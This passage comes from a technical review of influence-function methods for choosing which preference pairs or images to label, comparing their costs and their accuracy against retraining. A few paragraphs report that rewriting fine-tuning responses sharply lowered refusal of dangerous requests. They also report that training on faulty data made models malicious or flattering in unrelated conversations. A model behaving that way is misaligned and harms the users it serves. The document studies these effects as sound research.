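LESS combines LoRA gradients, random projection and cosine similarity. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it also adjusts training gradients with the running averages kept by Adam, a common optimizer. Cosine similarity removes the bias towards short responses, as the rescaling in ActiveDPO does. For preference pairs, it also discards the model's uncertainty, because scaling the two possible gradients, $-(1-p)d$ and $pd$, to length 1 removes $p$ from both. Without the Adam adjustment, the two scores are $c$ and $-c$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $q$ and $d$. Their average under the model's probabilities is $(2p-1)c$, which is no longer zero.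 This average is only a pseudo-label score scaled by the model's confidence, so a nonzero value is not evidence that labelling the pair would help.

The next table shows what each method computes in one round of active learning and has to repeat in the next.

| Method | Computed once per round | Computed for each pair | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | $s$, from repeated passes over the labelled set | One gradient | Stopping too soon |
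| LiSSA | $s$, from thousands of small batches | One gradient | Flat directions underestimated, plus noise |
| EK-FAC | Curvature of each layer, then $s$ | One gradient | No interaction between layers |
| DataInf | Gradients of labelled and reference pairs | One gradient | Too little correction for curvature |
| Random projection | The same gradients, compressed | One gradient, compressed | Noise in dot products |
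| TracIn | Reference gradient at each checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint | No curvature |
| LESS | Compressed reference gradients | Compressed LoRA gradients | No curvature or uncertainty |

### The cost of scoring a pool of pairs

Each preference pair needs only one gradient, because the loss gradients for its two possible labels are both multiples of $d$. For a pool of 100,000 pairs, plus 10,000 labelled pairs and 1,000 reference pairs, DataInf with compressed gradients needs 111,000 gradients, 90% of them for the pool. With Koh and Liang's settings, LiSSA replaces the 10,000 gradients for the labelled pairs with 50,000 Hessian-vector products.

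An algorithm that needs only influence scores can avoid computing gradients for the pool. The quantity $a=s^\top d$ is the rate at which the reward difference $\Delta$ changes as the parameters move along $s$. To estimate $a$, the algorithm can run each pair through the model with parameters $\theta$ and again with $\theta+\tau s$, for some small $\tau$, and divide the change in $\Delta$ by $\tau$. This needs no backward pass and much less memory, although rounding errors limit how small $\tau$ can be.

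Min and colleagues report how long it took to compute influence scores for a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 reference pairs. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing all the scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours, because it couldn't store the gradients and had to compute them at least twice.

If the 11.1 hours are on one GPU at 2 dollars an hour, scoring the pool costs about 22 dollars. Labelling the whole pool would cost 10,000 to 70,000 dollars at the 10 to 70 cents per pair reported for Skywork-Reward-V2. If the budget covers 1,000 labels and the algorithm scores the pool once, scoring adds 2.2 cents to the price of each label.

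Rescoring the pool in each of ten rounds of 100 labels adds 22 cents per label. That more than triples the cost of a 10-cent label and adds about a third to the cost of a 70-cent one, so the selection would have to save many labels to pay for itself. For comparisons that cost 2 to 5 dollars each, scoring adds only 4 to 11%. When labels are cheap, scoring a random tenth of the pool in each round reduces the added cost and still leaves 100 candidates for every label bought.

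Labeling the reference set can cost more than computing the influence scores. At 10 to 70 cents each, 1,000 labels cost $100 to $700, and collecting several votes per pair multiplies that.

### Smaller models, encoders and representations

Chen and colleagues' method, IProX, computes influence scores on a smaller proxy made from the target model, so each gradient takes less computation. It replaces the weight matrices in most layers with products of two thin matrices. Standard compression aims to reproduce the weights, but in their test on a four-layer network, the ranking of influence scores deteriorated much faster than the loss. A proxy can therefore predict almost as well as the original but give scores that select different examples. IProX prioritizes reducing the compression errors that affect the loss, then trains the proxy to match the original model's gradients and outputs.

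Computing the scores for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters took about 90 minutes on one GPU. IProX, which uses a compressed proxy for the model, took 43 to 51 minutes, including up to 7 to build the proxy. Using an existing Llama with 1 billion parameters instead took 40 minutes. In the main comparison, fine-tuning on the examples chosen by the largest proxy gave an average benchmark score of 48.97, compared with 47.35 for examples chosen by the small Llama and 49.05 for those chosen by the full model. The improvement over the small Llama seems to justify the extra ten minutes or so, but the proxy saves only about half the time the full model takes, and Chen and colleagues warn that heavier compression makes the proxy worse.

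IProX still needs a label to compute a loss gradient. For a preference pair, we could compute $d$ from the proxy without a label, and $p$ from a forward pass through the full reward model.

Influcoder estimates influence from the text of examples, so it doesn't need to compute a gradient for each new candidate. Kachler and colleagues compute LoRA gradients for a sample of examples, measure the cosine similarities between them, and train a small text encoder so that the similarities between its outputs match these values. Scoring a new example takes one pass through the encoder, which was 35 times faster than LoGra on a model with 4 billion parameters and 18 times faster on a related model with 1.7 billion. On the smaller model, Influcoder's total time, including set-up, fell below that of LESS after 7,100 examples and below that of LoGra after 25,000.

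In active learning, the encoder may need retraining after every round. Kachler and colleagues also find that it does much worse on unfamiliar data, and the candidates most worth labelling may be unlike anything in the labelled set. The encoder doesn't need a gradient for a new candidate, but it was trained on prompts with their responses, where the response was the label. For unlabelled preference pairs, one could train an encoder to predict the cosine similarity between $q$ and $d$. This approach would still need $p$ from the reward model, and the predicted similarity would leave out the length of $d$.

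Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of their comparison because its scores, which use gradients of the full network, agreed too poorly with LoRA scores. Compression may explain part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that the ranking can depend on which parameters the gradients are taken over.

RepT, a method by Li and colleagues, scores two examples by the cosine similarity of their signatures. Each signature comes from one layer of the network and joins the hidden state (the layer's output) at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the start of the response. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 10.3 for DataInf. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. On a LoRA model with 70 billion parameters, however, RepT was slightly slower than LESS.

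Only the hidden state is available without a label. Comparing hidden states can show that two prompts are alike, but not whether labelling one would raise or lower the loss on the other. RepT without its gradient would therefore measure relevance, and an algorithm would need another way to determine the direction of the effect.

Reward models allow a simpler use of hidden states that keeps the curvature. If training changes only the final layer, $d$ is the difference between the two responses' hidden states just before that layer. With 4,096 features, $H$ takes 67 megabytes and is easy to invert. The features stay fixed, so each response needs only one forward pass, whose result can be reused in every later round. A forward pass takes about a third as long as a full gradient computation, so scoring in the ten-round example would cost less than 1 cent per label instead of 22 cents. But the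 scores leave out a label's effect on the earlier layers, which may be most of its effect when the whole network is trained.

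## Tests of influence estimates against retraining

Influence scores are useful for choosing what to label only if they approximate the effect of training on those labels. To test this, researchers change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the measured effect with the predicted one. Influence estimates do well in small convex models. In large networks, the results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, partly because the experiments differ so much in design.

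### Designs and measures

The leave-one-out test removes one training example and retrains the model. It follows the definition of influence most closely, but needs one training run for every example tested. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a language model's behaviour to its training data, describes this as too computationally demanding to be practical.

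Removing a group of examples takes fewer retraining runs than removing examples one at a time. Researchers usually remove the top-ranked examples and compare the effect with that of removing a random group of the same size. If removing the top-ranked group has a larger effect, the ranking contains some information, though the test doesn't show how much.

In a more demanding test, researchers train a separate model on each of perhaps 100 random subsets of the data and predict each outcome by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outcomes.

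Active learning adds examples that the model has not been trained on. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on curating robot data, defines add-one-in influence for this case. The Hessian is computed without the new example, as in the derivation of the influence score above.

Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores scale, so a method that makes every effect ten times too large can get a perfect score. That suits active learning, but rank correlation covers the entire ranking, while annotators see only the top. If a method shuffles the best 100 of 1,000 candidates and ranks the rest correctly, the rank correlation is still about 0.999, even though a batch of ten would be a random draw from those 100. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, also argue that correlation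 over full rankings is a poor guide for data selection. They propose checking whether two methods agree on which of two examples matters more.

### Random variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the batches are random. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

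$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the outcome of one run on the changed data. A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data.

Variation between training runs can be far larger than the effect of a single example. Suppose the reference loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and one example lowers its average by 0.0001. Measuring that effect with a standard error of half its size takes 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. If 100 such examples together lower the loss by 0.01, eight runs with them and eight without are enough for the same relative precision.

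Noise also limits the score that a perfect method can reach. If outcomes vary as much between runs as between subsets, even perfect predictions of the average correlate at only about 0.7 with the outcomes of single runs. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore averaged 50 runs for every subset in *Better Hessians Matter*.

Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial parameters and the batch order, so that only the data can change the outcome. This removes the noise, but the result then applies to only one run. A method that retrains from scratch with new random numbers in each round needs predictions that hold on average.

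In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) set out to predict the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. They point out that some examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. An example that makes good runs better and bad runs worse would look harmless in a test that averages over runs.

### The favourable case

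Xu and Kazantsev tested the estimates for adding unseen examples to a small training set, as active learning does. In the experiment described earlier, with a logistic regression and 50 training sentences, the predicted effects of adding single sentences were close to the measured ones. For batches of ten, agreement worsened more under the best-case and worst-case rules than with the true labels. Different rules for the missing label also ranked the sentences very differently, so the choice of rule probably matters more in this setting than the approximation error.

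The experiment suits the theory because the loss is convex, training reaches the minimum, and the model is small enough for an accurate Hessian. A pretrained network represented each sentence with 768 features. Fifty sentences are far too few to determine that many parameters, so a penalty on large parameters supplied all the curvature in more than 700 directions. The penalty also keeps the leverage of new sentences low. The published plots show effects on the entropy of the model's predictions, not on the reference loss, although Xu and Kazantsev say their other goals gave similar results.

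The predicted effects of batches tended to be too large. In their 2019 study of groups, Koh and colleagues removed examples and found that the predicted effects tended to be too small. Leverage explains both errors. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, candidate B had a leverage of 4, so the formula's estimate of the effect of adding it was five times too large. Once B is in the training set, it supplies four fifths of the curvature, so the formula's estimate of the effect of removing it is only one fifth of the true effect.

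### Early tests on neural networks

According to Hong and colleagues, the 2019 study found high rank correlations for group removals, although the absolute errors could be large.

Basu, Pope and Feizi were more pessimistic in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, the paper showed that the estimates can disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that the result depends on network depth, the penalty on large parameters and the choice of test example. Epifano and colleagues (2023) later attributed part of the disagreement to the design of the evaluation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that random initialization and training account for much of the leave-one-out error.

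*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave a largely negative answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, cite it for the finding that examples with large influence scores can have a negligible effect on a model's behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, cite it as evidence that deleting or upweighting examples selected by influence often works little better than doing the same to random ones.

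### What the damped formula does measure

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation for the poor results. The formula with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix estimates the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining. This function is the penalized update to the current model that Grosse and colleagues describe in their account of damping.

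*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) writes out the objective for a group of examples. For a single candidate $z$ and current parameters $\theta_0$, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta_0)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. It equals the loss on labelled example $i$ at the new outputs, minus a straight-line extrapolation of that loss from the current outputs. It is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed. For a preference pair the label cancels, and $D_i$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and new predicted preferences. The objective therefore preserves the model's predictions on the old pairs, including its mistakes.

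When $\varepsilon=0$, both penalties are smallest at $\theta_0$, whether or not training had finished. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the divergences add up to about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. With $g=\nabla\ell(z,\theta_0)$, the objective is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(G+\lambda I)\,\delta+\varepsilon\,g^\top\delta,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \delta=-\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g.$$

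This is the damped influence formula, so *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as an exact influence on a different object, not an approximation to the usual one. It requires a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, as the usual classification losses are. The loss need not be convex in the network's parameters, and training need not be finished.

The four training points with a mean of 2 show the difference. Suppose training stopped early at $\theta_0=1.5$, and the candidate is again $y=7$ with weight 1/4. Retraining to the minimum gives 3. Without damping, the proximal objective is

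$$\tfrac12(\theta-1.5)^2+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-7)^2,$$

which is smallest at 2.6. It treats 1.5 as the right answer for the old data and never finishes the training that would have moved the model to 2.

This quantity can be useful for selection. If each round of active learning continues from the current parameters, the next update will resemble the proximal response, except for the effect of unfinished training, which is the same for every candidate. If each round starts again from random parameters, the response describes a model that has been discarded, and the ranking carries over only if the new model needs the same labels. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also interpret a score as the trained model's sensitivity to an example, then retrain to find out whether the example matters.

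Influence estimates need to be tested against retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* evaluates its estimates against the proximal response instead. Good agreement would show that an approximation computes that response accurately, but not that the new data would have the predicted effect on a freshly trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal response as a remedy for the original formula's unrealistic assumptions, but a better-defined target doesn't by itself make the rankings more useful.

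### Separating the causes of error

An influence estimate can be wrong because the loss is non-convex, training stopped before convergence, the curvature was poorly estimated, or the change to the training data was large. Recent experiments have begun to separate the effects of these four causes.

**Exact derivatives.** MAGIC doesn't use the Hessian. It works backwards through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the final loss depends on the weight of each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10; GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text; and the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA to follow instructions. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial parameters and batch order, and compared the losses on individual test examples with MAGIC's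 predictions.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. TRAK and EK-FAC, the best existing methods in the comparison, reached about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Their predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's were close to the measured losses without rescaling.

A first-order estimate can work in a non-convex network if the derivative is right. For changes of about 1%, the main problem with the older methods is how they approximate that derivative. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. They are designed to predict the average over training runs, and the test used one fixed run, so part of their error came from variation between runs that they were never meant to explain.

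MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed grew to 20%. Its derivative is exact, so this decline comes only from the error caused by large changes to the data. In active learning, adding a batch of 100 labels to 500 is also a 20% change.

An exact derivative also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training routines aren't smooth, and that no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict their results well. They found that training for a few hundred steps first, and treating the resulting model as the starting point, often fixes this.

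Computing the derivative for each predicted quantity takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An averaged reference loss counts as one quantity, so a large reference set needn't increase the compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that one derivative gives predictions for every possible subset, since it doesn't depend on which examples are removed. In principle, a candidate could be included in the training batches with a weight of zero, and the derivative would then estimate the effect of adding it. This would require a label for every candidate and its gradient at many training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments only test removing examples.

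Hong and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, and trained them on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 times on each, for a total of 5,000 runs. They then replaced the Hessian with increasingly crude approximations and measured the LDS at each step.

More accurate curvature gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did best, closely followed by Gauss–Newton, then Gauss–Newton without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC. The next table shows each simplification's share, in per cent, of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network.

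| Simplification | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton replaces the Hessian | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 |
| Use EK-FAC within each layer | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| Use K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

After ten passes, replacing the Hessian with Gauss–Newton accounts for most of the loss in accuracy but only 3.5% of the error in the curvature. The term that Gauss–Newton drops is large while the model still predicts its training examples badly, and it shrinks as training proceeds. Under Bae and colleagues' reinterpretation, Gauss–Newton is the right matrix for a model that hasn't finished training, but the exact Hessian predicted retraining better in this experiment.

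After 1,000 passes, the main losses come from ignoring interactions between layers and from K-FAC's cruder scaling. The LDS was lower in deeper networks for every method, including the exact Hessian. This is consistent with non-convexity being a separate source of error, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because greater depth also weakens the curvature approximations and changes how training proceeds.

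Removing half the data is also a much larger change than adding a batch of labels, and Hong and colleagues discarded directions with very little curvature instead of using damping. The ordering of the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them, but the ordering may not hold for transformers, which they didn't test.

### Removing influential text from language models

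Two studies from the autumn of 2026 ranked training text with EK-FAC, removed about 2.5% of it and retrained. Removal had large effects in one study and weak, inconsistent effects in the other.

Dai and colleagues trained five language models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between "adults" and "themselves". For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly show it and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that they had not used in the influence scoring.

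Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the pairs used for scoring lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

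Luo and colleagues tested four pretrained models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions to rank the fine-tuning examples, then selected the top and bottom 2.5%. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they tried other weights, the size of the effect wasn't consistently related to the size of the change.

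However, rewriting the responses in the same examples had strong effects. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses answered. Rewriting influential examples also had more effect than rewriting random ones. The table shows scores from a second experiment, on refusing dangerous requests, with OLMo2-7B. The scores are from HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which higher is safer. The score without any change was 0.841.

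| Change to the selected examples | Ranked most helpful | Ranked most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the supposedly harmful ones raised it. These differences of one or two hundredths are probably noise, but they don't support the predicted directions. Rewriting random examples to discourage refusal also had a large effect, so much of the effect came from the new responses, and the ranking added to it.

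This is a reason for active learning to score the size of an effect as well as its direction. The annotator may give a different response from the one used for scoring, and changing the response mattered for examples at both ends of the ranking. But Luo and colleagues rewrote every selected example to teach the same behaviour, whereas the effects of annotators' labels would differ in direction and partly cancel.

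One possible reason for the conflict with Dai and colleagues is that Luo and colleagues started with pretrained models. These may have learned when to decline before the experiment, from data that nobody removed. Dai and colleagues' small models learned all their grammar from sentences that the experiment could remove.

Kowal and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Training on such data can make a model malicious or flattering in unrelated conversations. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the models substantially reduced these traits in every setting. So influence scores can identify data that affects the behaviour of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least when the behaviour comes from the fine-tuning data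 and half the examples are faulty.

### Finding examples of a known kind

Some evaluations check whether the top-ranked examples have a property that ought to matter, without measuring the examples' effect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained a second model without the sentences that show it. The largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%. This confirmed that the model had learned the phenomenon largely from the removed sentences. The researchers then tested whether influence scores ranked such sentences highly.

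The scores compared each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on an incorrect one. With the best method for each phenomenon, up to 86% of the ten top-scoring sentences were of the expected kind for constructions such as "there are few cars". The share was at most 51% for two other phenomena, 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and gradient similarity without a Hessian was the weakest, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' results.

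A low share of expected sentences doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Sentences about a boy who hurt "his knee" can help a model learn "himself", and most of the unexpected sentences were related to the phenomenon in similar ways. Dai and colleagues found that direct examples made up less than 19% of the most influential sentences for 14 of their 15 phenomena. Where they could compare the two, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing 60,000 influential sentences of other kinds, which a test that counts only direct examples would have marked as errors.

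The results for facts do suggest a fault in the scoring. Of the top ten sentences for the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Methods for preference pairs that rescale gradients to remove a bias against long responses may have the same problem. The study used one random seed per model, so some differences between phenomena may be specific to those runs.

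DATE-LM includes a similar test, which hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. It scores methods by average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks every unsafe example first. For Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC scored 0.609, but 0.334 when the harmless data also included polite refusals of unsafe requests. A dedicated safety classifier scored 0.827 and 0.817 on the two versions. The influence scores depended more on the topic and style of a request than on whether the response was safe, and in preference data the two responses to a prompt share the same request topic and style.

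### Tests that add unseen examples

Most of these experiments only remove examples that the model has already learned. This is true of MAGIC, Hong and colleagues' digit networks, and the retraining by Dai and colleagues and by Kowal and colleagues. Luo and colleagues doubled an example's weight, which adds no new example either.

Influence estimates that accurately predict the effect of removing training examples may be less accurate for adding new ones. A training example already contributes to the Hessian, so its leverage can't exceed 1, while a candidate's leverage has no upper limit. A large network may also have fitted a training example so closely that the example's gradient is almost zero, even though removing it would change the model. An unseen candidate doesn't have that problem, but it may differ from all the examples used to estimate the curvature.

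DATE-LM is closer to active learning, because its selection tasks train a model on newly chosen data. In one task, each method used a reference set from the target benchmark to choose examples for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with LoRA. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (difficult reasoning). The table gives accuracy in per cent and each method's compute relative to random selection.

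| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three draws) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Keyword overlap (BM25) | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Similarity of hidden states | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| Weighted similarity of hidden states (RDS+) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

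The three random draws differed by up to 1.5 points on MMLU and 1 point on the other benchmarks. Given that spread, neither LESS nor gradient similarity was better than random choice on any benchmark. Comparing hidden states did better on two benchmarks with about half the compute.

In another task, the methods chose 100,000 documents to further train a model with 1 billion parameters. When training started from an early checkpoint, the average score on seven benchmarks was 46.7 with random documents, 47.6 with gradient similarity and 47.7 with a classifier that rates educational value. From a later checkpoint, the scores were 49.8, 50.3 and 50.6, in the same order. Each method had to select with some randomness to keep the documents varied, and Jiao and colleagues reported the best setting for each. With too much or too little randomness, the gradient-based methods could score below random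 selection.

The candidates in DATE-LM already had their responses, so it didn't test the methods with missing labels. Gradient similarity and LESS also leave out the Hessian, and the selection tasks didn't include EK-FAC. Of these tests, only Xu and Kazantsev's adds unseen examples one at a time and compares each predicted effect with the measured one. Its largest training set had 60 sentences.

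## Labelling experiments in image and text classification

A labelling experiment measures how accurate a model becomes when it trains on the examples a method selects, which is what someone paying for labels cares about. Predicting each example's effect accurately doesn't guarantee a good selection, because the batch may be full of near-copies, and a method that predicts these effects poorly may still pick useful examples. Researchers simulate these experiments on datasets that are already labelled. Influence-based methods beat random choice in most of these simulations, but their lead over the best rival method is smaller, and the experiments rarely show that influence is the cause.

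### Reading a learning curve

Learning curves can be compared by accuracy at the same number of labels or by the number of labels needed to reach the same accuracy. Papers often emphasize the second comparison, which can look impressive when the curves have flattened. On CIFAR-10, ISAL, the pseudo-label method of Liu and colleagues, matched the final accuracy of the best competing method with 1,200 (12%) fewer labels. At 9,000 labels, however, its lead in accuracy was only 0.65 percentage points.

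An experiment with a larger budget in the same paper incidentally gives a measure of the noise. Every method added 5,000 images per round until it had labelled all 50,000. All the methods were then training on the same data, yet accuracy averaged over five runs was 93.55% for ISAL and 93.25% for the rival. Between 8,000 and 9,000 labels, ISAL's accuracy rose by about 1.2 points, so a chance difference of 0.3 points would change the estimated saving by about 250 labels.

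### The reported savings

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN over ten rounds. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. The strongest competing method was coreset sampling, which picks the candidates whose features in the network are farthest from those of the labelled images. The table shows how many fewer labels ISAL needed to match the final accuracy of coreset sampling and of random choice.

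| Dataset | Labels at the start | Added per round | Saved against coreset | Saved against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 (12%) | 2,300 (23%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 (2.9%) | 1,300 (9.3%) |
| SVHN | about 1,465 | about 1,465 | 1,800 (12%) | 2,100 (14%) |

The paper's abstract includes the 12% for CIFAR-10 but not the 2.9% for CIFAR-100. The experiments date from 2021, and a network trained from scratch on a few thousand images is no longer a typical starting point, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

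Yao and colleagues' 2026 method, GOIMDA, takes its label probabilities from an ensemble. They contrast it with ISAL and with *Reliable Active Learning via Influence Functions* (Xia and Henao, 2023), which they describe as relying on the current model where labels are missing. They compared GOIMDA with BALD, a Bayesian uncertainty method that selects candidates on which plausible versions of a model disagree. On the MNIST handwritten digits, each run began with two labelled images per class and added one at a time. The table gives the median number of labels needed to reach each accuracy.

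| Test accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

GOIMDA needed 1% fewer labels than BALD at the lowest target and 28% fewer at the highest. There were only four trials, and the networks were small, with hidden layers of 392 and 128 units. But at 95%, GOIMDA's upper quartile was 1,206 labels and BALD's lower quartile was 1,514, so the difference is probably real for this network. GOIMDA also led on handwritten letters. On short phrases from film reviews, it did about as well as BALD, with a slight lead after 1,000 labels.

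On MNIST, GOIMDA was already well ahead of random choice at the lowest target, though barely ahead of BALD. ISAL did worse than all its rivals at the start. After it chose its first 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 58.4% for random choice. The model that chose them had classified only 45.5% of the test images correctly, so more than half of its pseudo-labels may well have been wrong. ISAL drew level with random choice at 3,000 labels and led by more than four points at 4,000, but its weak start is a problem for anyone who can run only one or two rounds of labelling.

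Large batches seem to have lowered accuracy less than the algebra of near-duplicates would suggest. In the larger-budget run, ISAL started with 5,000 random images, chose another 5,000 at once, and reached 89.3% accuracy. With its usual batches of 1,000, it reached 90.0% with the same total of 10,000 labels. However, CIFAR-10 is a curated dataset, and a pool with many copies of the same item would be a harder test. Yao and colleagues avoided the issue by labelling one image at a time. They expect that labelling the top-scoring candidates as a batch would lower accuracy because the candidates would overlap, and they leave a remedy to future work. Going from 20 to 1,150 labels one at a time requires updating the classifier and ten ensemble networks more than a thousand times.

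### How much the reference set contributes

In the image-classification runs, Liu and colleagues used the test set as ISAL's reference set, so they measured accuracy on the same labels that had guided ISAL's selection. Coreset and random selection did not use those labels. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and ISAL's training set also had 10,000 labelled images by the last round, so a project that started with neither set of labels would have to pay for 20,000. In the larger-budget run, training on 20,000 randomly chosen images gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for ISAL with 10,000 training labels and 10,000 reference labels.

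The test set needn't be so large, since a few hundred images might give a similar average gradient. Liu and colleagues didn't vary its size, but they tried replacing it with images that the method had already labelled. They also tried leaving out the Hessian. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Version | 3,000 labels | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAL, test set as reference set | 67.72 | 81.24 | 85.96 | 89.26 |
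| The same without the Hessian | 67.54 | 80.54 | 85.72 | 88.60 |
| First 1,000 labelled images as reference set | 67.06 | 80.57 | 85.71 | 88.92 |
| All labelled images as reference set | 67.12 | 80.11 | 84.88 | 88.71 |
| Coreset | 67.66 | 79.93 | 85.36 | 88.61 |
| Random | 67.55 | 77.77 | 83.09 | 86.50 |

With all the labelled images as the reference set, ISAL's advantage over random choice at 9,000 labels falls from 2.8 points to 2.2, so most of it doesn't come from the test labels. The lead over coreset seems to depend on them, as it falls from 0.65 points to 0.10 at 9,000 labels and becomes a deficit of 0.48 at 7,000. The ablation doesn't test ISAL with a separate reference set of a size that a project could afford.

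It is surprising that using the training set as the reference set works at all, because near the end of training the gradient of the average training loss is close to zero, except for the part that balances the penalty on large parameters. $q$ therefore contains little information about what the model gets wrong. If selection still beats random choice by two points, much of the gain must come from something other than a well-chosen reference set.

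GOIMDA uses the test inputs as its reference set, which gives it an advantage over BALD and random choice, since neither uses them. The advantage is weaker than ISAL's because GOIMDA gets the labels for those inputs from the ensemble and never sees the true ones. In practice, a project could use other unlabelled images from the same source, although Yao and colleagues didn't test whether that works as well.

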